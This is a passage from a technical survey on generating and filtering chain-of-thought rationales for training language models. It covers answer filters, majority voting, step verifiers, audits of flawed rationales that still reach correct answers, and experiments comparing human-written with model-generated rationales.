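The value of an answer filter depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose that a share $s$ of the rationales are sound and correct, and that each of the others reaches the right answer by luck with probability $g$. The proportion of kept rationales that are false positives is then

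$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

Filtering rationales by whether their final answer is correct keeps some unsound ones that reach the right answer by luck. Suppose half the generated rationales are sound and all of those reach the correct answer. If an unsound rationale has a 0.01 probability of doing so, as it might for an open numerical question, about 1% of the rationales kept are unsound. With random guessing, the share rises to 17% for questions with five options and 33% for yes-or-no questions.

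The Fine-tune-CoT teacher answered only 53.6% of the yes-or-no questions in StrategyQA correctly. If its unsound rationales had reached the right answer half the time, only 7% of all its rationales would have been sound, and 87% of those kept would have been false positives. Unsound rationales may reach the wrong answer more than half the time, which would make the true proportion of false positives lower, but checking a yes-or-no answer is clearly a weak filter. Ho and colleagues checked some of the kept rationales by hand and found false positives.

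Taking more samples can make the problem worse on hard questions. A model that guesses at random on a five-option question will reach the correct answer in about 13 of 64 attempts, and the filter will keep all of those rationales. Zelikman and colleagues tried more random sampling instead of hints and found that it substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning and led to worse models.

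### Voting when no answer is known

When the correct answers to a set of questions aren't available, a developer can treat the model's most frequent answer to each question as correct. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this voting method as a way to answer questions, and found that five or ten samples gave most of the benefit. Huang, Gu and colleagues used the method to build training data in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). They sampled 32 rationales per question from Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model, kept every rationale that reached the most common answer, and fine-tuned the same model on them.

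In one of their questions, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four main courses at $20 each, and tips 20% of the total. The correct amount is $90 × 1.2 = $108. The table shows an invented vote of ten on this question next to one on the potato problem.

| | Restaurant bill | Potatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 108 | 63 |
| Ten sampled answers | 108 (seven times), 96 (twice), 90 (once) | 135 (six times), 63 (three times), 72 (once) |
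| Winner | 108 | 135 |
| Added to the training data | Seven rationales with the right answer | Six rationales with the same mistake |
| Discarded | Three with wrong answers | Three with the right answer and one with a wrong one |

The vote works on the restaurant bill because the wrong samples contain different errors: one omits the tip and two omit the appetizer. It fails on the potato problem because most samples contain the same misreading of "the rest". Counting distinct answers, as Diao and colleagues did, would not distinguish the two questions, since each has three distinct answers.

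Taking more samples does not fix a majority vote when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a question with two possible answers, the model's most frequent answer is wrong whenever each sample has less than a 50% chance of being right. If that chance is 40%, the correct answer wins a vote of nine samples 27% of the time and a vote of 33 only about 12% of the time. With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

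Huang and colleagues found that an answer with a larger share of the votes was more likely to be correct. Because they kept every rationale that reached the winning answer, a wrong answer that narrowly won contributed fewer training examples than a right answer that won easily. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) is stricter and accepts a winning answer only when the votes are sharply concentrated on it and it is well ahead of the alternatives. A strict threshold would exclude the potato problem in the table, but would keep it if nine out of ten samples had ended in 135.

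*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chart-reading model on its own majority answers from eight samples. On kinds of chart where the majority had been wrong, particularly scatter plots, training further entrenched the wrong answer, although the size of the effect varied. The experiment used 250 training examples and trained on answers, so it is only indirect evidence about rationales.

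Other recent work on voting uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own sampled outputs instead of training it to reproduce fixed targets. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training could collapse when the votes came from the model as it changed during training, because this rewarded agreement even when the answer was wrong. Taking the votes once, from a fixed earlier version, made training much more stable.

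In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson and Huang (2026) argue that wrong votes do lasting damage only if they push the model's parameters in a common direction, because each update combines many questions. In five models, they found that the errors mostly cancelled out, and that an update based on votes closely matched one based on correct answers. The match held for individual updates, however, and training on correct answers still produced a better final model.

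Running code to check rationales can overturn a majority vote for a wrong answer. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a model turn each rationale's calculations into a short program, then ran it. If the program's result matched the rationale's answer, that rationale counted for more in the vote. With a weight of three, the three correct potato solutions would have nine votes and beat the six wrong ones. But a program that copied the wrong solutions would compute 8 × 9 + 7 × 9, get 135 and confirm the mistake, so the check is better suited to catching arithmetic errors than misread questions. The approach improved results most on harder benchmarks, where wrong majorities were also more common.

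### Scoring steps and checking claims

A step verifier is a model trained to judge each step of a rationale. Lightman and colleagues trained one on the human labels in PRM800K to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied the estimates to score a whole solution. If every step has an estimate of 0.98, a 10-step solution scores 0.82 and a 50-step solution scores 0.36, so applying one cut-off to every solution will discard long rationales more readily than short ones.

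Such a verifier needs thousands of labelled steps, or another model to label them, but it can catch a miscalculation that an answer filter would miss. The confused solution to the course problem would be harder to catch, because the verifier would have to compare one case with another to find the fault. A verifier may also penalise a false start that the model corrects later in a long trace.

When a question comes with documents, a judge can check every claim in the rationale against them. This would catch the wrong birthplace for Buddy Rich, but it cannot confirm a true claim that the documents don't cover. A rationale can also pass this check and still fail as an argument, for example by attaching a true fact to the wrong person. Documents may also introduce facts that the student model doesn't know, a risk that the training method FLAME was designed to reduce.

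### SCOTT: favouring text that depends on the answer

Some generated rationales are true but don't explain the answer. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues examined 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for given answers and found that 42% added no information to the question and 37% did not justify the answer. For example, when asked why a Bengal cat could not survive on pancakes alone, GPT-3 wrote, "A Bengal cat cannot survive eating only pancakes."

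SCOTT changes how the teacher chooses each token. The teacher estimates the token's probability twice, once with the correct answer $a^*$ in the prompt and once with a wrong answer (or none), $a'$. The method then picks the token $t$ with the highest value of

$$P(t \mid a^*) + \log \frac{P(t \mid a^*)}{P(t \mid a')}$$

where both probabilities also depend on the question, the demonstrations and the text so far. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.30 with either answer. Its logarithm is zero and its score is 0.30. Another has a probability of 0.20 with the correct answer and 0.05 with the wrong one, which gives it a score of 0.20 + 1.39 = 1.59. Ordinary decoding would choose the first token, and SCOTT chooses the second.

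The teacher's rationale for why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries originally included "The back is not a fruit." With SCOTT, the teacher wrote that the spine is needed to support the body. Human judges found that 63% of SCOTT's rationales for StrategyQA supported the answer, compared with 48% under ordinary decoding, though the judges agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.26).

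SCOTT needs access to the teacher's token probabilities, so Wang and colleagues used GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The method also does not ensure that a statement is true. The researchers relied on this when they deliberately gave the teacher wrong answers and collected rationales for them, to help train students to follow their own reasoning. In one of their examples, the European wildcat preys on the black-tailed jackrabbit, an American animal. SCOTT's rationales are post hoc even when they are correct, because the method favours text that depends on a given answer.

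### Repairing a student's draft

Two methods from late 2026 begin with the student model's own attempt. They are based on the idea that a student learns more easily from text close to what it would have written, provided the mistakes are corrected.

*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions that come with documents. The student writes four drafts, and the method selects one, preferring a draft with the correct answer. A teacher then rewrites it using the documents, removing unsupported claims and making the connections between facts explicit. The teacher sees the correct answer only if the draft's answer was wrong. Finally, an untrained copy of the student reads the question, the documents and each version of the rationale. The method discards versions from which this copy cannot recover the answer, and keeps the one that makes the correct answer most probable.

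In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on a set of multi-step questions called MuSiQue.

| Training target | Exact matches on MuSiQue | Exact matches on 2WikiMultiHopQA, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.2% | 47.9% |
| The student's own correct drafts | 42.6% | 52.1% |
| Revised and repaired drafts | 58.4% | 68.6% |

The improvement over training on answers alone is small on MuSiQue and large on the other benchmark. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs, because the full method also puts extra weight on the answer's tokens during training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their final check doesn't establish that each step is correct. The copy of the student also has the documents, so it may find the answer without using the rationale.

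Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, sample a student model's answers repeatedly to decide how to repair mathematical solutions. They call a mistake "stubborn" if at least 60% of the student's answers are wrong and at least 80% of the wrong ones are identical. The invented potato vote meets both conditions, because seven of the ten answers are wrong and six of those seven are the same. For a stubborn mistake, the teacher has to explain the misconception and argue against it in several ways. If the wrong answers vary, the teacher supplies a complete method. If the student is usually right, the teacher changes the solution as little as possible.

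The teacher finds the first wrong step, keeps the student's text up to that point and writes several continuations. A filter removes continuations that reach a wrong answer. From the rest, the method selects the one whose first eight sentences have the highest average log-probability for the student, on the grounds that turning away from the mistake is the hardest part to learn. In 90% of the training examples, the question includes the student's wrong attempt, and the student learns to write a short diagnosis followed by the corrected solution.

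This procedure uses the shared mistakes that make a majority vote fail, but it needs a known answer to identify them. It also relies on the teacher to find the first error. If the teacher marks a later step instead, the faulty step stays in the text the student learns to write, and the answer filter accepts it as long as the continuation reaches the correct answer.

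## Audits that count errors in generated rationales

Filtering rationales by their final answer leaves some flawed ones in the training data. To count them, auditors read rationales that reached the right answer and look for wrong steps. Most of these audits cover mathematics, and they usually examine solutions to test questions rather than training data. A teacher model writes both in much the same way, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a filter lets through.

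### Minerva and ProcessBench

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, audited Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They read the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 random questions from MATH, 20 at each of its five difficulty levels. They estimated that 8% of the solutions with correct answers were false positives, meaning that the reasoning was wrong. The rate was below 5% at the easiest level, 15% at the fourth and 30% at the hardest. Each level had at most 20 correct answers, so a single solution changes that level's rate by at least five percentage points. The 8% average gives more weight to levels where the model got more answers right, so the hardest questions count for less.

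The researchers also sampled 256 solutions per question and looked at questions where only one had the right answer. They estimated that 30% of these lone correct solutions were false positives. A developer who keeps sampling solutions to a hard question until one has the correct answer will collect many such solutions.

For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts find the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of mostly olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and avoided taking too many from the weakest or strongest models. The table covers only the solutions with right answers.

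| Test set | Correct-answer solutions | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Every model had higher error rates on harder problems, and none was notably worse than the rest. The rate on MATH is more than twice Minerva's, although most of these models were newer and better at mathematics. One likely reason is that they correctly answered more of the hard questions, where correct answers most often come with flawed reasoning. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the table does not show the error rate of data generated by a current teacher model.

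### Why hard and multiple-choice questions are worst

The share of unsound rationales among those an answer filter keeps depends on $s$, the share of all rationales that are sound, and $g$, the chance that an unsound one reaches the right answer. If 60 of 100 rationales are sound and the other 40 each reach one of four answers at random, 10 of the 40 will reach the right one. The filter then keeps 70 rationales, and 10 of them (14%) are unsound. The table compares this case with a harder set of questions and with questions whose answers are difficult to guess.

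| | Four options ($g = 0.25$) | Open answer ($g = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions ($s = 0.6$) | 14% | 0.7% |
| Harder questions ($s = 0.2$) | 50% | 3.8% |

Fewer rationales are sound when the questions are harder, and more of the unsound ones still reach the correct answer when the questions are multiple choice. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found wrong steps in medical rationales even when the chosen option was correct.

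The ProcessBench figures, however, imply that flawed solutions reach the right answer far more often than random guesses would. If $g$ were 0.01, a flawed share of 51.8% on Omni-MATH would mean that fewer than 1% of all solutions were sound and that the models answered about 2% of the questions correctly. Models of that time did much better. Minerva's results also suggest that flawed solutions do better than random guesses, though the evidence is weaker. The 62-billion-parameter version answered 27.6% of MATH questions correctly, and if 8% of those solutions were flawed, about 3% of its unsound solutions had the right answer.

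### How a wrong argument reaches a right answer

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws into four types: jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. In one solution, the model assumed three values of an unknown function and derived the answer from them without justifying them. In another, it calculated the sum of the cube root of 4, the cube root of 2 and 1 as 3.318 instead of about 3.847. The annotators could overlook minor slips that did not affect the answer, so their standard was more lenient than ProcessBench's.

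False positives again became more common as the problems got harder, and their rate also depended on the kind of model. On the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher false-positive rate than a Qwen mathematics model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model more often skipped steps or made logical errors. Generating more solutions and having another model pick the best one raised accuracy but did not close the gap between correct answers and sound solutions. The study did not cover models that write long reasoning traces.

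*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a small Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Annotators checked the model's solutions to problems from four test sets and sorted the false positives into six types.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without ruling out zero, but x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
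| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case required | 18 |
| Error that the answer ignores | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

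Some of these flaws would matter much more to a student than others. Forgetting to rule out zero leaves a small gap in an otherwise useful solution, but a student trained on a miracle step learns to write an answer that the preceding reasoning does not support.

Miracle steps may occur because the model already has access to the answer. To test this, the researchers had it answer without any working and checked whether its top 64 candidates included the correct answer. They did for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other kinds of false positive. By comparison, 64 different random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model probably memorized some answers during pretraining, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. If they are right, $g$ can be high even when a question has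 a large and varied range of possible answers, because the model isn't guessing at random. Well-known competition problems, which appear in many reasoning datasets, would be particularly vulnerable to this.

### Newer models

Mang and colleagues also gave 32 hard questions to four leading models of 2025. Human annotators judged 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers to be false positives, as were 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The researchers had chosen questions that the small Qwen model never answered correctly by sound reasoning, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary competition problems. The o4-mini solutions were very brief, which made it hard to tell whether a step was missing from the reasoning or only left out of the written solution.

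*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected more than 5,000 human-judged proofs and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required, while o3 lost almost 30%. Two teacher models with similar final-answer accuracy could therefore supply training data of quite different quality. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 solutions with correct answers (6.6%) scored very low on a measure of how well they covered the expected steps.

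Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, audited GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Each model wrote numbered solutions to 79 questions. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error, or 16%. The researchers then checked whether each error affected the argument for the answer:

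- Eight errors were in exploratory passages or the model repaired them before its conclusion.
- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were mistakes in numbers or algebra that did not change the requested answer.
- Two undermined the argument itself.

In one of the two serious cases, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge would raise or lower a resonance frequency. The generated rationale was that the amplitude would fall, so the model answered "down". That answer was correct only because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency.

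The false-positive rate for these models is thus 16% under a strict definition and 1% if only errors that undermine the argument count. The strict count better indicates how many false statements a student would learn to write, since ordinary fine-tuning also includes the harmless ones in the loss. The lower count is more relevant to whether the student is trained on valid reasoning that leads to the answer. Even for these models, 24 flawed solutions are too few for a precise rate, and the physicists and models that labelled the solutions may have missed subtle errors.

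### Public and synthetic datasets

Besides errors in model-written rationales, datasets contain faulty questions and reference answers. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check 5,440 mathematics items from OpenThoughts. An item passed only if the question was well posed, the reference answer was valid and the worked solution had no more than minor faults. After the audit and the removal of duplicates, 3,322 items (61%) remained. The 39% removed includes duplicates and items that the model could not validate, so it is not an error rate. The same model passed 97% of the hardest problems in MATH, which has human-written solutions.

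*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used a Qwen model to audit 38,272 problems from the OpenMathReasoning dataset and removed 4,471 of them (12%). Of the removed problems, 1,623 had a reference answer that was a description in words, which is hard to compare automatically with a model's answer. Another 987 lacked essential information in the problem or the answer.

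Errors in the answer key can be worse than missing information, because they make the filter discard sound rationales and keep ones that repeat the mistake. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 Humanity's Last Exam questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or made no physical sense.

Newly invented questions have no answer key. For *MathDebugger* (2025), Liang, Qiang and colleagues had three models answer 2,000 synthetic mathematics questions, after annotators had excluded faulty questions. The annotators judged 610 of the answers (30.5%) wrong. Of these, 317 had errors of logic, 232 of calculation and 61 of expression. The error rate was 20% on questions based on GSM8K and 37% on those based on MATH. One of the three models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so a developer with a stronger teacher should get fewer errors. These figures are for unfiltered data,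 so they can't be compared directly with the false-positive rates above.

### How far to trust the judges

Human experts often disagree about where a solution goes wrong. ProcessBench kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on the first error, and it discarded about 30% of solutions under this rule. In the final set, the first three annotators had agreed on 80% of the Omni-MATH solutions without errors but only 48% of those with errors. Because flawed solutions caused more disagreement, discarding disputed cases may have lowered the reported error rates. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers science and logic, discarded about 15% of its solutions during annotation.

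Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' judgments of errors in solutions with those from a debate between two AI models. The two sets of judgments agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of cases. When both identified an error, they placed it at the same step only 51% of the time. A count of flawed rationales is therefore more reliable than a step error rate, which depends on judging each step separately.

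Showing judges the correct answer can make them seem better at checking reasoning than they are. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models judge the physics solutions with and without the reference answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions caught and the share of sound ones approved, was 64% without the answer and 80% with it. But the extra errors the judges caught were in solutions with wrong answers, which filtering by final answer would have removed anyway. For solutions with correct answers and flawed reasoning, detection fell by 8 percentage points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

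The researchers then gave seven of these models false reference answers. When the false reference matched a solution's own wrong answer, the models flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they saw the true answer. When it contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, they marked a step in the reasoning as wrong rather than the conclusion. An auditor who gives a model the answer key may therefore miss many false positives, and any mistakes in the key will distort the count further.

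Weaker models are poor judges even without this problem. The false-positive study by Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models were unreliable at spotting flawed reasoning. On MathDebugger's easier questions, the best of 14 language models judged 82% of the answers correctly, but approving every answer would have scored 80%. On the harder questions, the best model scored 79%, compared with 63% for approving everything. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) stopped using smaller models to check proofs because they were too inaccurate or favoured proofs by certain models.

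Stronger models are more accurate judges. GPT-5 judged proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus* with 90.8% accuracy, about the same as people. Mang and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human annotators on 88% of 859 solutions. It caught 295 of the 304 false positives that people had found, but flagged 93 of the 555 solutions that people considered sound. Almost a quarter of the solutions it flagged were therefore sound by the human standard. Even a fairly accurate judge can thus give a misleading total. An audit that relied on Gemini alone would have reported a false-positive rate of 45% instead of 35%.

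Some developers label each step in a solution by having a model continue from it several times. They mark the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that this often mislabels steps, because a model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. They trained verifiers on different kinds of labels and tested them on ProcessBench, using a score that combines success on flawed and sound solutions. The verifier trained on human labels scored 56.5, compared with 46.5 for labels from a model judge and 40.1 for labels from continuations, although the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of either of the others. When the researchers kept only solutions on which the two automatic methods agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data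 remained.

Human audits are therefore still useful for checking automatic ones, but they are too expensive to cover a whole training set. Annotating MathDebugger's questions took two months and cost about $50,000. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of step-by-step judgments of solutions to recent open-ended mathematics problems, took more than 500 hours of human work.

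## Experiments comparing human-written with model-generated rationales

Researchers have tested whether such errors make generated rationales worse training data than human-written ones by fine-tuning copies of the same model on each kind, using the same questions. The copies trained on generated rationales usually score higher, in some cases even when every generated rationale ends in a wrong answer. Researchers disagree about why.

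### Early comparisons

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, had GPT-3 explain the answers in three question-answering datasets. They trained T5 both to answer the questions directly and to write the explanations, then tested the direct answers. The best version for each dataset scored 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points higher than T5 trained on answers alone. With only 50 training questions from CommonsenseQA, adding the explanations raised accuracy from 22% to 29%. An earlier study had trained T5 in similar ways on crowdsourced explanations and found no benefit. But the studies were separate, and crowdsourced explanations of that period could be as poor as those in CoS-E, so the contrast is weak evidence about carefully written human text.

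Human judgments of quality may also be a poor guide to what helps a model. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, used two versions of GPT-2 to write explanations for ECQA. Raters found valid reasoning in 28.5% of one version's explanations and 10.7% of the other's. A classifier that read the explanations along with the questions was 46.0% accurate with the better-rated set and 46.8% with the worse-rated set. The classifier learned to use explanations rather than write them, so the result is only indirect evidence about rationales as training targets.

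Two studies from 2023 used larger students. *Improving Large Language Model Fine-tuning for Solving Math Problems* found that PaLM 2 models did significantly better after training on GPT-4's solutions from PRM800K than on the human solutions in MATH. *Beyond Human Data* found that PaLM 2 models learned more from model-generated solutions than from human ones in both mathematics and programming. The advantage was greater for the larger model, PaLM 2-L, so it is not limited to small students.

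### Familiar wording

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) compared human-written rationales with ones by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models fine-tuned on them were Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, both already trained to follow instructions. Each training set had 1,000 questions, or fewer for MBPP and HumanEval, which are sets of Python programming tasks. The table gives accuracy on test questions from the same dataset as the training questions.

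| Dataset | Mistral: human | Mistral: GPT-4 | Mistral: Claude | Llama: human | Llama: GPT-4 | Llama: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| MATH (algebra) | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% | 12.6% | 15.0% | 13.7% |
| ECQA | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% | 63.1% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| MBPP | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% | 20.0% | 20.2% | 20.4% |
| HumanEval | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% | 14.0% |

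Training on GPT-4's text gave better results than training on human text in all ten comparisons, and training on Claude's text did so in nine, though several of the differences for Llama are tiny. On GSM8K, training on the human solutions barely improved Mistral, which scored 41.3% beforehand.

Training on human-written explanations could also lower a model's accuracy on other tasks. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41.3% to 25.8% after training on ECQA's human explanations, and Llama's fell from 35.0% to 13.2%. After training on GPT-4's explanations of the same questions, Mistral scored 46.2% and Llama scored 37.9%.

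Ren and colleagues found that generated rationales had much lower perplexity for the student models than human-written ones, even before training. They proposed that a model learns better from familiar text. To test this without changing the content, they had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers and sorted the versions into sets with lower and higher perplexity. The lower-perplexity set did better in all 12 comparisons, although one difference was only 0.1 points. On algebra, Mistral scored 30.3% when trained on GPT-4 text with a perplexity of 2.10 and 23.1% when the perplexity was 4.66.

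This is good evidence that wording matters, but wording may not explain the whole gap. On GSM8K, Mistral scored about 5 points lower when trained on the less familiar GPT-4 paraphrases and almost 17 points lower when trained on the human solutions.

Rationales written in a model's own style also need sound reasoning. When Mistral was trained on its own correct answers to ECQA questions, it scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% when trained on human explanations. Many of its rationales had reached the right option without good reasoning. When Mistral was trained on human explanations it had rewritten in its own style, it scored 69.0%. Rewritten GSM8K solutions raised accuracy from 43.4% to 51.0%, even though the researchers had to discard about a quarter of them for wrong answers. No stronger model took part in the rewriting, so the improvement cannot have come from a teacher's better knowledge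 of mathematics.

### Right answers, wrong answers and human solutions

Chandra and colleagues tested how much familiarity could make up for errors. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT answer each training problem 64 times and built one set of rationales with right final answers and another with wrong ones. They then trained separate copies of a student model on each set and on the human solutions. The table gives the highest accuracy each copy reached during training.

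| Test set | Student | Human-written | Generated, right answers | Generated, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 22% | 23% |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 49% | 43% |

The MATH sets contained roughly 6,000 to 7,500 solutions. The GSM8K sets had only 594 each because Gemma made so few mistakes on that benchmark. The MBPP sets had 354. The MBPP solutions are programs without explanations, so they resemble rationales only in that they set out a procedure.

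The human solutions were a weak baseline. Llama scored 39% on GSM8K and 19% on MATH after training on them, and scored the same with four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Gemma likewise scored 17% on MATH in both conditions.

Reporting the best score reached at any point favours student models whose accuracy fluctuates. Across its MATH runs, Llama averaged 17% with human solutions and 15% with wrong-answer rationales, reversing the order in the table. The GSM8K result is much more reliable, with averages of 25% for human solutions and 49% for wrong-answer rationales. Chandra and colleagues also repeated Gemma's MATH experiment with five random seeds. The mean best scores were 16.2% for human solutions, 18.3% for wrong-answer rationales and 22.3% for right-answer rationales. Wrong-answer rationales consistently outperformed human solutions, but by about 10 of the 500 test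 problems.

A rationale with a wrong answer can be mostly sound, like the course solution that reached 15. In one GSM8K problem, Chelsea divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags and loses half of one bag. Gemma correctly calculated that each bag held 6 kilos and that the torn one had 3 left, but then counted the three intact bags as 3 kilos each and answered 12 instead of 21. The researchers examined ten of Gemma's wrong-answer rationales and found only minor problems in six. They also examined ten with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. These samples are very small, but they help explain why the two sets could be about equally useful.

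The rationales were not equally useful on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, the model can make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86 by writing (86 − 50) + 63 − 42.

| Student | Four examples in the prompt | Wrong-answer rationales | Right-answer rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9% | 18% | 34% |

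Both sets came from the same teacher, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the difference. A failed Countdown attempt never shows the student a complete successful search, whereas a failed solution to a word problem may be correct until its last line. Countdown has no human-written solutions, so these results cannot show whether correct human text would have done better than incorrect generated text.

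Qwen2.5-1.5B was an exception on mathematics. Before training, it already scored 53% on MATH and 69% on GSM8K. Its best MATH score, 56%, came from training on human solutions, while training on Gemma's gave 52% or 53%. On GSM8K, it scored about 70% with all three kinds of data. The advantage of generated rationales may therefore be largest for student models that have not yet learned to solve such problems.

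### Human solutions in a model's words

Chandra and colleagues next had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human solutions while following the same logical steps. On MATH, this raised Gemma-2-2B's best score from 17% to 20%. The paraphrases were the best training data for the larger student, Gemma-2-9B, raising its score from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% for the teacher's own rationales that reached the right answer.

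The effect was even greater on some programming problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 28% on MBPP after training on human programs and 46% after training on rewritten versions. The rewriting instructions required keeping the same logic and function signature, so the 18-point improvement is hard to attribute to better reasoning.

Lower perplexity only partly explains the mathematics results. Paraphrasing reduced it from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 3%, which seems small for such gains. The paraphrases may have differed in other helpful ways. In an example about the chance that a random point in a square falls inside a circle, the paraphrase names the area formula and ends with the "Final Answer" line that the test prompt requires, while the human solution does neither.

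### Adding wholly flawed rationales

The wrong-answer rationales contained much sound reasoning, so Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B-IT write solutions in which every step was meant to be wrong. In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade require 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons require. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gives 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers mixed such solutions with right-answer rationales and trained Gemma-2-2B on the mixtures.

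| Training set | Best accuracy on MATH | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% | 0.86 |
| Generated, right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% wholly flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% wholly flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% wholly flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| 100% wholly flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

The student could tolerate some errors in the generated solutions because they were familiar to it. Even when a quarter of them were wholly flawed, the generated set was about as good as the human-written one. But accuracy fell from 23% to 8% across the generated sets although their loss at the start of training was nearly the same, so correctness clearly mattered when familiarity stayed constant.

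The smaller share of sound solutions in each mixture could explain some of the decline, but not all of it, because the student trained only on flawed solutions did worse than the 12% it had scored with no examples and no training. The series still doesn't show what error rate is safe in ordinary generated data, because a rationale that passes an answer filter may contain a wrong step or two but rarely consists entirely of invented formulas.

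### Fifty problems, rewritten four times

The human solutions in GSM8K and MATH are short and leave out the writer's false starts. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could write more useful solutions. They asked volunteers who had competed in mathematics to solve 50 difficult problems and record their thinking in detail. Over three further rounds, they added labelled stages such as "But wait...", then added simple special cases, and finally put the steps in the order someone might discover them.

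For comparison, the researchers had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, attempt each problem 512 times, then chose one solution of similar length with the right answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set and tested it on 256 competition problems. The table shows the average accuracy of 64 separate attempts and the accuracy of a majority vote among them.

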